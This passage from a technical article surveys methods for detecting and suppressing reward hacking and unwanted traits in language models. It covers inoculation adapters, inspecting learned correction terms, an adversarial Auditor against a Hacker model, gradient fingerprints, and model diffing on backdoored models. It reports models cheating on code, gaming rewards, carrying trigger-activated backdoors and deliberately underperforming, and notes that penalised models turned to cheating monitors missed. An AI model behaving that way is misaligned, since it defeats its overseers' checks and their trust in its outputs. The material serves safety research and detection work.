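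Prompting for the unwanted behaviour during training works poorly if no prompt can bring it out, perhaps because the model refuses or does not yet have the ability. In reinforcement learning, the prompt may also lead the model to try more bad strategies. The model may still show the behaviour after training, but only when a trigger is present.

#### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter. They first train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a new adapter on the real data, which shows wanted and unwanted traits together. Finally, they remove the frozen adapter and keep the new one. Since the frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the new one to learn it.

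They compared this method with others in nine setups, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from five families. In one setup, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Here, inoculation adapters reduced the harmful answers more than inoculation prompting did, and the models answered in French about as often with either method.

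Across all nine setups, the basic method strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. A likely reason is that the new adapter learns to work with the frozen one, so some of what it has learned stops working when the frozen one is removed.

Two variants add gates that are meant to reduce this loss. A gate is a small set of trainable parameters that weakens an adapter for some inputs by multiplying parts of its signal by numbers between 0 and 1. The gated version applies the gates to the frozen adapter. The complementary-gated version also strengthens the new adapter where the gates weaken the frozen one. The gates have a learning rate 30 times that of the new adapter, so that they adjust before it has learned much.

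The gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. The complementary-gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as ordinary training did, but suppressed the unwanted ones only about as strongly as preventative steering. Methods that kept more of the wanted traits generally also kept more of the unwanted ones.

The confidence intervals for these averages are wide, and results varied greatly between setups. The researchers say the size of any advantage over the best existing methods remains uncertain. The comparison with inoculation prompting also somewhat favours the new method, because they chose three of the nine setups for traits that prompts fail to bring out.

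Those three setups do show what an adapter can add. In one, researchers trained a model on French text enciphered by shifting every letter. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. No instruction could make the model use a cipher it had never learned, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With each of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to write ordinary French without reliably acquiring the cipher, even though its training data contained no unencoded French.

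The frozen adapter's content matters. An adapter of the same size filled with random numbers gave results similar to those of ordinary training. An adapter that carried an unrelated trait reduced unwanted behaviour in some setups, but much less than the correct one did. In most setups, the correct adapter also lowered the loss at the start of training, as one would expect if it already accounted for part of the data.

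An adapter can also learn more than its designers intended. One setup used a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Training the inoculation adapter directly on flattering answers would have taught it both flattery and instruction-following. The researchers first attached a temporary adapter for following instructions, so that the inoculation adapter would learn mainly flattery. Without a way to read what an adapter has learned, engineers have to anticipate such mixtures.

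#### Traits that return in certain contexts

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may have learned to misbehave only on prompts that resemble it, so good behaviour on ordinary prompts does not prove that the model has lost the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues found that unwanted traits could return when a prompt shared keywords or sentence structure with the inoculation prompt, mentioned the subject of the training data, or even told the model to do the opposite.

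They tested their adapters with such prompts in three setups where inoculation prompting leaves these triggers. They found no new triggers with the basic method and a few weak ones in one setup with the gated version. The complementary-gated version had clear triggers in two setups, though weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. The complementary-gated version, which kept the most wanted behaviour, was therefore also the most likely to hide unwanted behaviour from an ordinary test.

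Testers may not think of the prompts that trigger harmful answers, so the researchers also had an AI agent search for more prompts in two of the setups. The agent held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models and collected the prompts that caused the most harmful answers. These prompts did not make the models trained with basic or gated adapters significantly more harmful than the original model. The researchers reasonably call this weak evidence, since a search of this size could easily miss a rare trigger.

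### Separating the adapters without labels

Both approaches require engineers to recognise at least some of the unwanted behaviour in advance. Ward and colleagues mention a 2026 blog post whose author tried to do without labelled answers from training. The author wrote pairs of honest and cheating solutions to programming problems, ran them through a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and calculated the average difference in activations to get a steering vector that should point towards cheating.

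The first plan was to use this vector as the monitor. It seemed to work, but so did a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the author had added ready-made cheating solutions to the early training data, and almost any vector could distinguish these from the model's own answers. Without these ready-made solutions, no steering vector detected cheating well enough to serve as a monitor.

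The author then used the vector to set the starting values of two LoRA adapters, one pointing towards cheating and the other away from it. Both adapters learned from every training answer, with no routing and no labels. At the end of training, the model cheated on 52.9% of attempts with both adapters on. Resetting the adapter that had started out pointing towards cheating cut this to 19.5%, a reduction of about 63%.

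However, when the author repeated the experiment with the starting directions reversed, the model still cheated on only about 22% of attempts after the reset. With just 32 problems in the evaluation, the difference between 19.5% and 22% could easily be chance. Much of the reduction may have come from removing half of what the model had learned, regardless of which half. After the reset, the model solved only about 17% of the problems honestly.

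## How to inspect a correction term

Besides resetting an adapter, engineers can inspect a correction term in several ways, depending on what they can access. The least demanding methods need only the training logs. Others require the ability to rerun the model, a sample of its answers, or access to its internal values.

### Reading the training logs

Engineers should log the correction separately from the total, and log more than its average. Suppose a reward for chatbot answers consists of a main score plus a learned correction. Half of the answers cite a source and half do not. In both groups, the main scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correction adds 1 to answers that cite a source and subtracts 1 from the rest.

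The correction averages zero, so it doesn't change the mean reward. But if a developer keeps the higher-scoring half of the answers as training data, 84% of the kept answers cite a source, compared with 50% without the correction.

The correction's average absolute value of 1 would show that it is active, and the correction accounts for half of the variance in the total reward. Separate averages for answers with and without a cited source would show where it acts, but only if somebody recorded which answers cite one. If the logs contain only length, and both groups are equally long, the correction's correlation with length is zero and the logs don't reveal the pattern. Engineers can avoid this problem by reading the answers with the largest positive and negative corrections, because they don't have to guess the relevant feature in advance.

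A strong negative correlation between the correction and the main score suggests the correction is undoing it, as happened when Cao and colleagues reversed a robot's reward. In constrained training, the multipliers similarly show which limits conflict with the objective.

If the total reward rises during training while the main score stays flat, the whole gain comes from the correction. Either the policy has moved towards answers that receive higher corrections, or training has changed the correction term itself. Engineers can tell which by rescoring a fixed set of old answers, whose corrections change only if the term has changed.

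### Switching off, shuffling and moving the term

The developer cannot tell from the logs whether the correction in this example is right. Answers with sources may be better than their main scores indicate, or the sources may add nothing. The table covers both cases. An answer's true quality is the main score plus the correction if the correction is right, and the main score alone if it is wrong. The developer keeps the top half of the answers with the correction as fitted, with it switched off, or with its values shuffled at random among the answers.

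| Correction | Kept answers that cite a source | Average quality if the correction is right | Average quality if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 84% | 1.17 | 0.48 |
| Switched off | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Without an outside judgement of quality, the developer can measure only the share of kept answers that cite a source and the average total score of those answers, which is 1.17. Both are the same whether the correction is right or wrong. Inspection can show that a correction has an effect, but no method of inspection can show whether it repairs an error or hides one without an outside judgement of quality.

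If raters were perfectly accurate, judging about 60 answers from each selection would be enough to put the expected difference between "as fitted" and "switched off" at two standard errors. Real raters make mistakes, so a developer would need more answers.

Ablating a term shows how much the result depends on it. A large effect is not evidence of a hidden error, because removing a correct friction term from a simulator also makes its predictions worse. If nothing changes, the term may do nothing, or the test inputs may not activate it. Ablating a term in a finished model, as Ward and colleagues did with one of GRAFT's adapters, measures something different from retraining without the term, because the other parts of the finished model have adapted to it.

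Ablation is more informative when the loss is measured on both the training data and unrelated data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. They found a direction in which the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's even on unrelated text, and they reset the activations along that direction to the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two models, and in the third it changed no more than when they reset a control direction. In the two models where it fell, the learned shift helped on the training data but hurt on ordinary text, which suggests overfitting.

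Shuffling a correction's values across inputs keeps their average and spread but breaks their link to particular inputs. If quality falls, the correction contained useful information about those inputs, as Poolwise's prompt means did. If quality stays the same, the correction's values were unrelated to quality, as in the last column of the table. Shuffling also adds noise, so engineers should compare the result with what happens when the term is switched off.

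Engineers can also test the correction on data from a new distribution. If it still helps, it has captured something the two datasets share. But if the only evidence that it helps is agreement with human ratings, the shared feature may be a flaw, such as raters in both datasets liking long answers. A correction that fails on new data may still have been right on the old data. For example, a friction correction fitted at efforts up to 4 can be useless at 20.

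### Rebuilding the reward from a model's answers

An outside auditor may have neither the logs nor the reward. In February 2026, Beigi, Jin and colleagues, in *IR3*, introduced a method that needs only answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a new network receives one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and it learns to pick out the tuned model's answer. It gives answer i the probability

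exp(R_i) / (sum of exp(R_j) over all five answers)

where R is the network's score. If the tuned model is the best policy under a KL penalty, the best-fitting R equals the reward used in training, up to its scale and a prompt offset. The offset cancels here as it does in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the method cannot detect errors in it.

In tests on five known reward models, the rebuilt reward ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way as the real one. GPT-4 also compared answers from new models trained on the rebuilt rewards with answers from the original tuned models. It preferred the new models' answers 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected from identical models.

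A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the rebuilt reward into a sum of many features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. To find the hacking features, the researchers use about 100 to 500 answers already labelled as hacked. A feature counts as a hacking feature if it raises the reward on these answers and its average contribution to them is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward model that favoured length, 22 features qualified, including ones for restatement and unnecessary caveats. The remaining features make up the clean part of the reward.

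The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a random clean one. AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91 for the hacking part, 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward, and 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as length. They also report that over 90% of flagged answers were hacks. Averaged over all thresholds, this share was 78% to 84%, so it can exceed 90% only at some thresholds. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, the share of clean answers flagged by mistake.

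In a test with a known true reward, further training on the clean part alone raised the average true reward from 3.52 to 4.21. This is better evidence for the split than the detection scores, because it uses an independent measure of quality. But the split depends on the labelled examples, so a kind of hacking that nobody has labelled can end up in the clean part.

### Looking inside the reward model

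A reward model calculates thousands of internal numbers for a response before reducing them to one score, so two responses with the same score can have very different internal numbers. Largely the same group (Beigi, Jin and colleagues) used this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026). They train a detector called the Auditor to read the internal numbers. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a language model that learns to get high scores from the reward model without alerting the Auditor.

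The Auditor's examples of honest work are responses that people preferred, and its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response, apparently for a different reason. To find these exploits, the method takes the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one in the internal representations, and looks for Hacker responses that lie in a different direction.

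The researchers compared 500 honest responses with 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 0.91 for the honest responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's estimated probability of honesty averaged 0.89 for the honest responses and 0.21 for the exploits. Depending on the kind of exploit, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of honest responses and missed 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits.

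Even with these rates, most of the Auditor's flags would be wrong if exploits were rare. If 1% of 10,000 code responses were exploits, the Auditor's error rates for code imply that it would flag about 95 exploits and 554 honest responses, so only one flag in seven would be right. The rates may also be optimistic, because they imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, while the average in the researchers' other tests was 0.82.

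As a control, the researchers shuffled the preference directions used to select exploits, and the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.66. When they left the directions out entirely, it fell only to 0.78. The directions therefore contributed only a little, and the shuffling result alone would have made them look more important than they were.

The researchers also tested the Auditor on kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. When they trained it on flattery and tested it on excessive length, or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test exploits involved cheating on code, the AUROC dropped to between 0.55 and 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Auditor can also miss exploits that result from errors in the human preferences, since those preferences are its standard for honest work.

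In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for reward hacking without needing examples of it. They train a reward model with a compact internal representation, which should keep only what helps to predict preferences. In that representation, they measure how far each new response lies from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for how much those earlier responses varied in each direction. A response counts as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the earlier ones would be expected to lie that far out.

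The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply in runs with an ordinary reward, so engineers could use it to decide when to stop. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacks consistently appeared as outliers. But outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation were not a reliable sign of hacking.

The threshold should keep false alarms near 1% for the model's old behaviour, but the rate could be higher for new behaviour, because a model that has learned to answer better in an unfamiliar way could also produce outliers. GPT-4 labelled hacks from a list of familiar kinds, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

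### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, April 2026) proposes looking for cheating in the gradients. For each answer, the method calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. To save computing time, it does this only for small adapters in five layers, then compresses the result into a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers. An algorithm sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then labels one group as cheating based on 16 answers from each.

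For mathematics and programming, the researchers planted hints in the prompts, such as the right answer disguised as a problem number, then swapped each hint for a wrong one. An answer counted as cheating if the model got the problem right with the correct hint but wrong with the incorrect one. This is a rerun test that changes the input instead of the model. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can sometimes get right by guessing. For these, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

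The F1 score was around 80% on programming and logic. TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short to see how soon the model can answer, scored about 60% on both. A language model that simply read the answers scored about 10% on programming and 40% on logic.

On mathematics, the fingerprint method's score started at 77% but fell to 16% once about 92% of the answers involved cheating. The algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it fails when nearly every answer belongs in the same group. The researchers sensibly recommend the method for early detection. An engineer who applies it late could get a badly misleading result.

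At the first mathematics checkpoint, 36% of the answers in the group labelled as cheating were honest. In programming, the larger problem was undetected cheating. The language model judged 94% to 100% of the answers it read from the "honest" group to be honest, but the swapped hints showed that only 55% to 59% of the answers in that group were. An outside judge is therefore useful only if they can recognise the error, and they may miss it if they read only plausible reasoning.

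### Reading what an adapter has learned

Engineers can compare a model's activations with and without an adapter to find out what the adapter has learned. Minder and colleagues ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the differences between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. They also amplified the averages and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. A model trained on false facts about baking then included recipes and cooking terms in its answers to unrelated questions.

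An AI agent received these results and could ask both models up to five questions. It identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent without the results, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent. All 33 models had a planted aim, so the test did not measure how often an agent would report a planted aim where there was none.

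Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, show why such a rate matters. They trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For each one, they also trained a harmless model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false alarms. In one, a method ranked the trigger near the top of its list for the backdoored model, but ranked it just as high for the harmless model, which had also learned to respond to the trigger.

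Even a real difference may not be the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a test on a model trained to make a hidden assumption about gender. The assumption rarely affected the model's answers to the 1,000 test prompts, and both methods in the comparison picked up side effects of the fine-tuning instead. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reasonably calls its method for comparing models "a first step for discovery that must be followed by rigorous validation".

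### Planted and unplanted hacks

Researchers planted most of the errors in these studies or knew in advance how to recognise them, because they needed labels to measure accuracy. This probably makes the detectors look better than they would be in practice. Minder and colleagues argue this about their own results. When they mixed the fine-tuning documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, none of their agents could reliably identify even the general aim of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable trace.

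*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the scores two models give to each possible next token instead of their activations. This worked better when the training data was mixed, but it found only about a third of the biases in models with many planted ones. The paper also describes an earlier exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

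A developer can rely less on known hacks by asking people to rate a random sample of outputs without seeing the scores. The sample should include outputs where the correction is close to zero, because the correction may be missing an error there. Raters may also notice problems that no detector was built to find, much as users' complaints led OpenAI to discover the goblins.

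## What constraining a correction term reveals

Besides inspecting a correction term as it stands, engineers can give it less freedom, refit the model and see what changes. They can restrict a term in four main ways:

- Charge for its size, with a penalty like the price of slack in constrained training.
- Limit its capacity, for example by using a small network or a low-rank adapter.
- Fix its sign or region, for example by letting it only lower rewards, or only act on answers of more than 500 words.
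- Forbid it from imitating the main model, so that it can only make changes that the main model could not make by adjusting its own parameters.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in how informative they are, q, and in how tiring they are to read, h. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and the true reward is q − h. The designers forget about reading effort and use the proxy θq. A learned correction picks it up and adds bh. Training fits θ and b to accurate ratings of the true reward by minimising

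average of (q − h − θq − bh)² + λb²

where λ sets the price of a large correction. If q and h are uncorrelated, the average squared error is (1 − θ)² + (1 + b)². The best θ is then 1 and the best b is −1/(1 + λ), which leaves an error of λ²/(1 + λ)². This is 0 without a penalty, 0.25 at λ = 1 and 0.81 at λ = 9. With a free correction, the fit is perfect and gives no sign that the designers' formula omits something. As the penalty rises, the omission shows up in the error.

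If the true reward were q, the best correction b would be 0 and the error would stay at 0 for every penalty λ. Fitting with several different penalties can therefore distinguish a correct formula from a wrong one that b compensates for, which a single good fit cannot do.

### Error that moves into the main model

Informative answers are often long, and long answers are tiring, so q and h may well be correlated. The table compares the uncorrelated case with a correlation of 0.9.

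| Penalty λ | θ, uncorrelated | Error, uncorrelated | θ, correlation 0.9 | Error, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Correction removed | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

With the correlation, removing the correction raises the error only to 0.19, because θ drops to 0.1. The main model now undervalues informative answers, which compensates for the reading effort it leaves out. Most of the misspecification has moved from the correction into the main model, where it no longer shows up in the error.

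The refitted formula works only while informative answers are also tiring. If the chatbot starts writing answers in which q and h are unrelated, the formula's error rises to 1.81. If θ had stayed at 1, the error would be 1. The constraint has made the main model worse outside the training data, even though the error on the training data looks tolerable. In Ward and colleagues' experiments, penalties for detected cheating had a related side effect: models turned to cheating that the monitor missed.

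Engineers can prevent the shift by fitting θ with a free correction, then removing the correction without refitting θ. The error is then 1, the full variance of h, whatever the correlation between q and h. This method needs more data when the two are strongly correlated, because at a correlation of 0.9 the estimate of θ has about five times the variance it would have if they were uncorrelated. The shift cannot occur in a hand-written reward with fixed weights, because training cannot change it, but it can occur in a reward model whose quality score and length score share a network.

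### Discrepancy terms that cannot imitate the simulator

In the Kennedy–O'Hagan model, many pairs of simulator parameters and discrepancy functions fit the data equally well. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, removes this ambiguity by requiring that

∫ (∂η/∂θ)(x, θ) × δ(x) dx = 0

Here ∂η/∂θ is the simulator's sensitivity, or how much its output at x changes when θ changes slightly. A discrepancy δ that satisfies this equation is orthogonal to the sensitivity. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) explains that this constraint stops the discrepancy from mimicking changes in the parameters.

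The equation follows from defining the right θ as the one that minimizes the squared error between the simulator and reality. If part of the remaining gap resembled the effect of changing θ, then changing θ would shrink the gap, so θ would not be the closest fit.

In the chatbot example, the sensitivity of θq is q, so the correction may use only the part of h that is uncorrelated with q, which is h − 0.9q. The true reward then splits in exactly one way:

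q − h = 0.1q − (h − 0.9q)

Orthogonality makes θ identifiable, but θ is then 0.1, the same as without the correction. The correction's variance is only 0.19, although the quantity the designers left out has a variance of 1.

Plumlee's falling-ball example shows the same shift in a physical system. The simulator includes gravity but no air resistance, and the unknown parameters are the gravitational acceleration and the initial velocity. Their true values are 10 and −1 (the ball starts out moving downwards), but over the first second the fitted values of 6 and −1.5 bring the simulator much closer to the real path. The simulator predicts a fall of 6 metres in that second with the true values and 4.5 metres with the fitted ones.

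Plumlee estimated the path from eight simulated observations. With the ordinary discrepancy prior, the range of plausible simulator curves stayed wide even when there was little measurement noise. With the orthogonal prior, the range narrowed as the noise fell, until the curves were hard to tell from the real path. This helps anyone who wants the best stand-alone simulator, but it does not recover the strength of gravity. Plumlee accepts this and calls the parameter an "artifact" of the system, the simulator and the chosen loss. In another of his examples, the best slope for a straight-line simulator is about 3.6 under squared error and about 3.2 under a loss that also counts errors in the slope.

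*Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues, 2026) extends the constraint to corrections placed inside a model, much like adapters in a network, rather than added to its output. Estimates of the model's parameters became nearly uncorrelated with estimates of the correction. The model's predictions without the correction were also meaningful, though only "with respect to a specified loss function".

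The full constraint would be hard to apply to a large neural network. The network's parameters can change its output in so many ways that a correction that could not reproduce any of those changes would have little left to correct. Even for simulators, the constraint takes extra computation. *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) finds that Plumlee's method gives results comparable to its own but takes significantly longer to run. The constraint seems better suited to a hand-written reward with a few adjustable weights.

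### Using knowledge of where the error lies

Engineers who want the physical value can use what they know about the discrepancy. For example, air resistance matters little while the ball is moving slowly. *Physical Parameter Calibration* turns this kind of knowledge into a constraint on the average discrepancy over a chosen range. The table lists the parameter value that each constraint gives with unlimited data. The ball's initial velocity is known here, so the closest fit gives a gravitational acceleration of 7.41 instead of 6.

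| Constraint | Falling ball (true value 10) | Simple machine (true value 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator as close to reality as possible | 7.41 | 0.566 |
| Discrepancy averages zero over the whole range | 7.76 | 0.574 |
| Discrepancy averages zero over the early part | 8.94 | 0.628 |
| Discrepancy has its true average | 10 | 0.65 |

The early part is the first half-second for the ball and efforts up to 1 for the machine. The engineer needs only a rough idea of the physics to choose it, and the choice removes much of the error. To get the exact answer, the engineer has to know that air resistance holds the ball up by 0.374 metres on average, and finding that number is about as hard as measuring the resistance itself.

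For the simple machine, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's friction-like prior gave an average estimate of 0.641 from 31 observations, compared with 0.535 for the usual prior.

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* proves that a more flexible version of the averaging method is also identifiable. As in the original, the proof holds for any averages the engineer assumes, and the suggested default is zero. An engineer who assumes a wrong average can therefore get a unique, precise but wrong answer.

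### The smallest correction that fits

A related approach accepts only a near-perfect fit and looks for the smallest correction that achieves it. Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, use it to add a neural network to an incomplete physical equation. Their method, APHYNITY, minimises

size of the correction + λ × forecasting error

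and keeps raising λ while forecasting errors remain. In this formula λ multiplies the error instead of the correction, so a high value enforces the fit. Missing physics therefore shows up in the size of the correction and not in the forecasting error.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from three systems. They left one part out of each equation: the chemical reactions in a reaction–diffusion system, the damping of a wave, and the friction of a pendulum.

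| System | Parameter error without correction | Parameter error with APHYNITY | Size of correction, incomplete equation | Size of correction, complete equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion | 67.6% | 2.3% | 67 | 0.0000015 |
| Wave | 10.4% | 0.31% | 71 | 4.5 |
| Pendulum | 13.2% | 4.0% | 132 | 8.5 |

The correction shrank in all three systems when the equation was complete. For the pendulum, it was 2.3 with the true equation and the right parameter values, but 623 when the researchers assumed only that energy is conserved. Engineers can thus use its size to judge how much an equation leaves out, if they have something to compare it with. It was not zero even for the true equation because the researchers generated the data with a different numerical solver, and the network partly corrected for that.

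Most of the improvement in the parameters came from adding a learned correction, not from keeping it small. For the reaction–diffusion system, a network trained without regard to the size of the correction reduced the parameter error from 67.6% to 6.39%. APHYNITY, which also keeps the correction small, reduced it to 2.33%.

Yin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, exactly one smallest correction exists, and that the main model is then the version of the equation closest to reality. The same kind of fit gave θ = 0.1 for the chatbot, yet here it recovered the physical parameters surprisingly well. At least for the pendulum, this is probably because the missing friction term hardly resembles the rest of the equation. Gravity pulls the pendulum towards the middle, while friction opposes its motion, so the two are nearly uncorrelated over a full swing. For the falling ball, however,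 air resistance always opposes gravity, so lowering the gravitational acceleration can have a similar effect.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

In reinforcement learning, the trained weights are the starting weights plus a change, so the whole change can be treated as a correction. In May 2026, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restricted where this change could go. Their method has three steps:

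1. Train the model briefly on clean examples with ordinary supervised learning.
2. For each weight matrix, find the 1, 5 or 10 directions in which this training changed the matrix's output most.
3. During reinforcement learning, remove the part of every update that lies outside these directions, and give the strongest directions the most weight.

The idea came from comparing a clean run with one with reward hacking. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the reward-hacking run, the similarity was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

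Deng and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems that contained a loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it did not reach that level in 400 steps, and with 5 or 10 directions, the model did not hack the reward until step 200. The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, after one and two passes through the training data.

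| Method | Highest | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation are existing methods that make training smoother without restricting its direction. They slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

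The restricted runs kept their true reward but stopped improving, or nearly stopped, after the first pass. Deng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which fewer directions suppress hacking more strongly but leave less room to learn. The method also depends on clean examples of honest progress. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would have helped, because discarding most of each update might delay hacking regardless of which directions remain. The researchers call the study preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole.

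Engineers can also compare a restricted run with an unrestricted one as a test, even if they don't know the true reward. If the unrestricted run reaches a proxy reward of 0.9 almost at once, while the reward rises slowly in a run limited to directions useful for honest mathematics, they have a reason to read the unrestricted model's answers. Without the comparison, the restricted run would look like slow learning.

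### What a rise in the error can mean

If constraining the correction raises the error, the objective may be wrong, but the main model may instead have too little capacity. Suppose the true reward is q + k, where k measures whether an answer's calculations are correct. The designers want to reward both, but their main network is too small to check calculations, so the correction term checks them instead. When the correction is penalised, the errors are again 0, 0.25 and 0.81, although nothing is wrong with the objective.

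Engineers can test whether the main network was too small by training a larger one with the correction switched off. If the error stays high, capacity was probably not the problem. If the error disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the larger network might have learned to estimate an omitted quantity, such as reading effort, from other features of the answer.

When a correction only fits noise, by contrast, raising the penalty on it reduces the error on new answers and slightly increases the error on the training answers. Suppose the true reward is q, and training uses 100 ratings with random errors of variance 1. An unpenalized correction then adds about 0.01 to the average error on new answers. With a penalty of λ = 1 it adds about 0.0025, and with λ = 9 about 0.0001. Engineers should therefore use data held out from fitting to measure the effect of a constraint.

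A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error that neither the main model nor the correction can represent raises the loss equally at every λ. The curve also stays low if the main model starts to fit what the correction had been fitting. Engineers should therefore record the main model's parameters at each λ along with the error. In the correlated example, the error at λ = 1 is only 0.13, but θ has dropped from 1 to 0.24.

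### Testing with a constraint and keeping it

Constraints can do harm if they stay in place after the test. In the worked example, the correction was right, because the true reward does include reading effort. The error of 0.81 at λ = 9 is a sign that the formula is faulty, but it is also harm caused by weakening the correction. Removing prompt offsets similarly harmed the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, however, got worse results when they left out the penalties on their reward correction.

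This objection applies mostly to constraints in the finished system. Engineers can tighten the constraint on a copy of the model, learn from the result, and release the original with its correction intact. If they find out what the correction was supplying, they can add that to the formula instead.

A harder objection to answer is that a useful constraint requires knowing the form of the error in advance. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, calls such knowledge "crucial" for calibration. A general penalty on the correction's size does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that small corrections are more plausible than large ones. Designers who forgot about reading effort would have had no reason to expect a large correction that depends on it.

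Trying many values of λ reduces dependence on any single assumption. Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, combine penalties on the size and complexity of corrections with an orthogonality constraint. They still warn that their method "does not escape fundamental identifiability limits", and they recommend varying the penalty strength to see whether a correction comes from the data or from the prior. A correction that keeps its shape over a wide range of penalties is more likely to reflect the data. Engineers can also vary the kind of constraint, for example by allowing only negative corrections in one fit and only positive ones in another.

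No series of fits can show whether the ratings are right. Suppose the designers want q, but the raters also mark down tiring answers, so the ratings equal q − h. The errors at each λ are the same as before, but now the formula is right and the correction has learned the raters' bias.

To tell these cases apart, engineers again need outside judges who know what the designers want. The engineers can freeze the main model, remove the correction, and show the judges the answers whose scores change most. In the example, these are the most and least tiring answers to read, and the judges can say whether reading effort should count.
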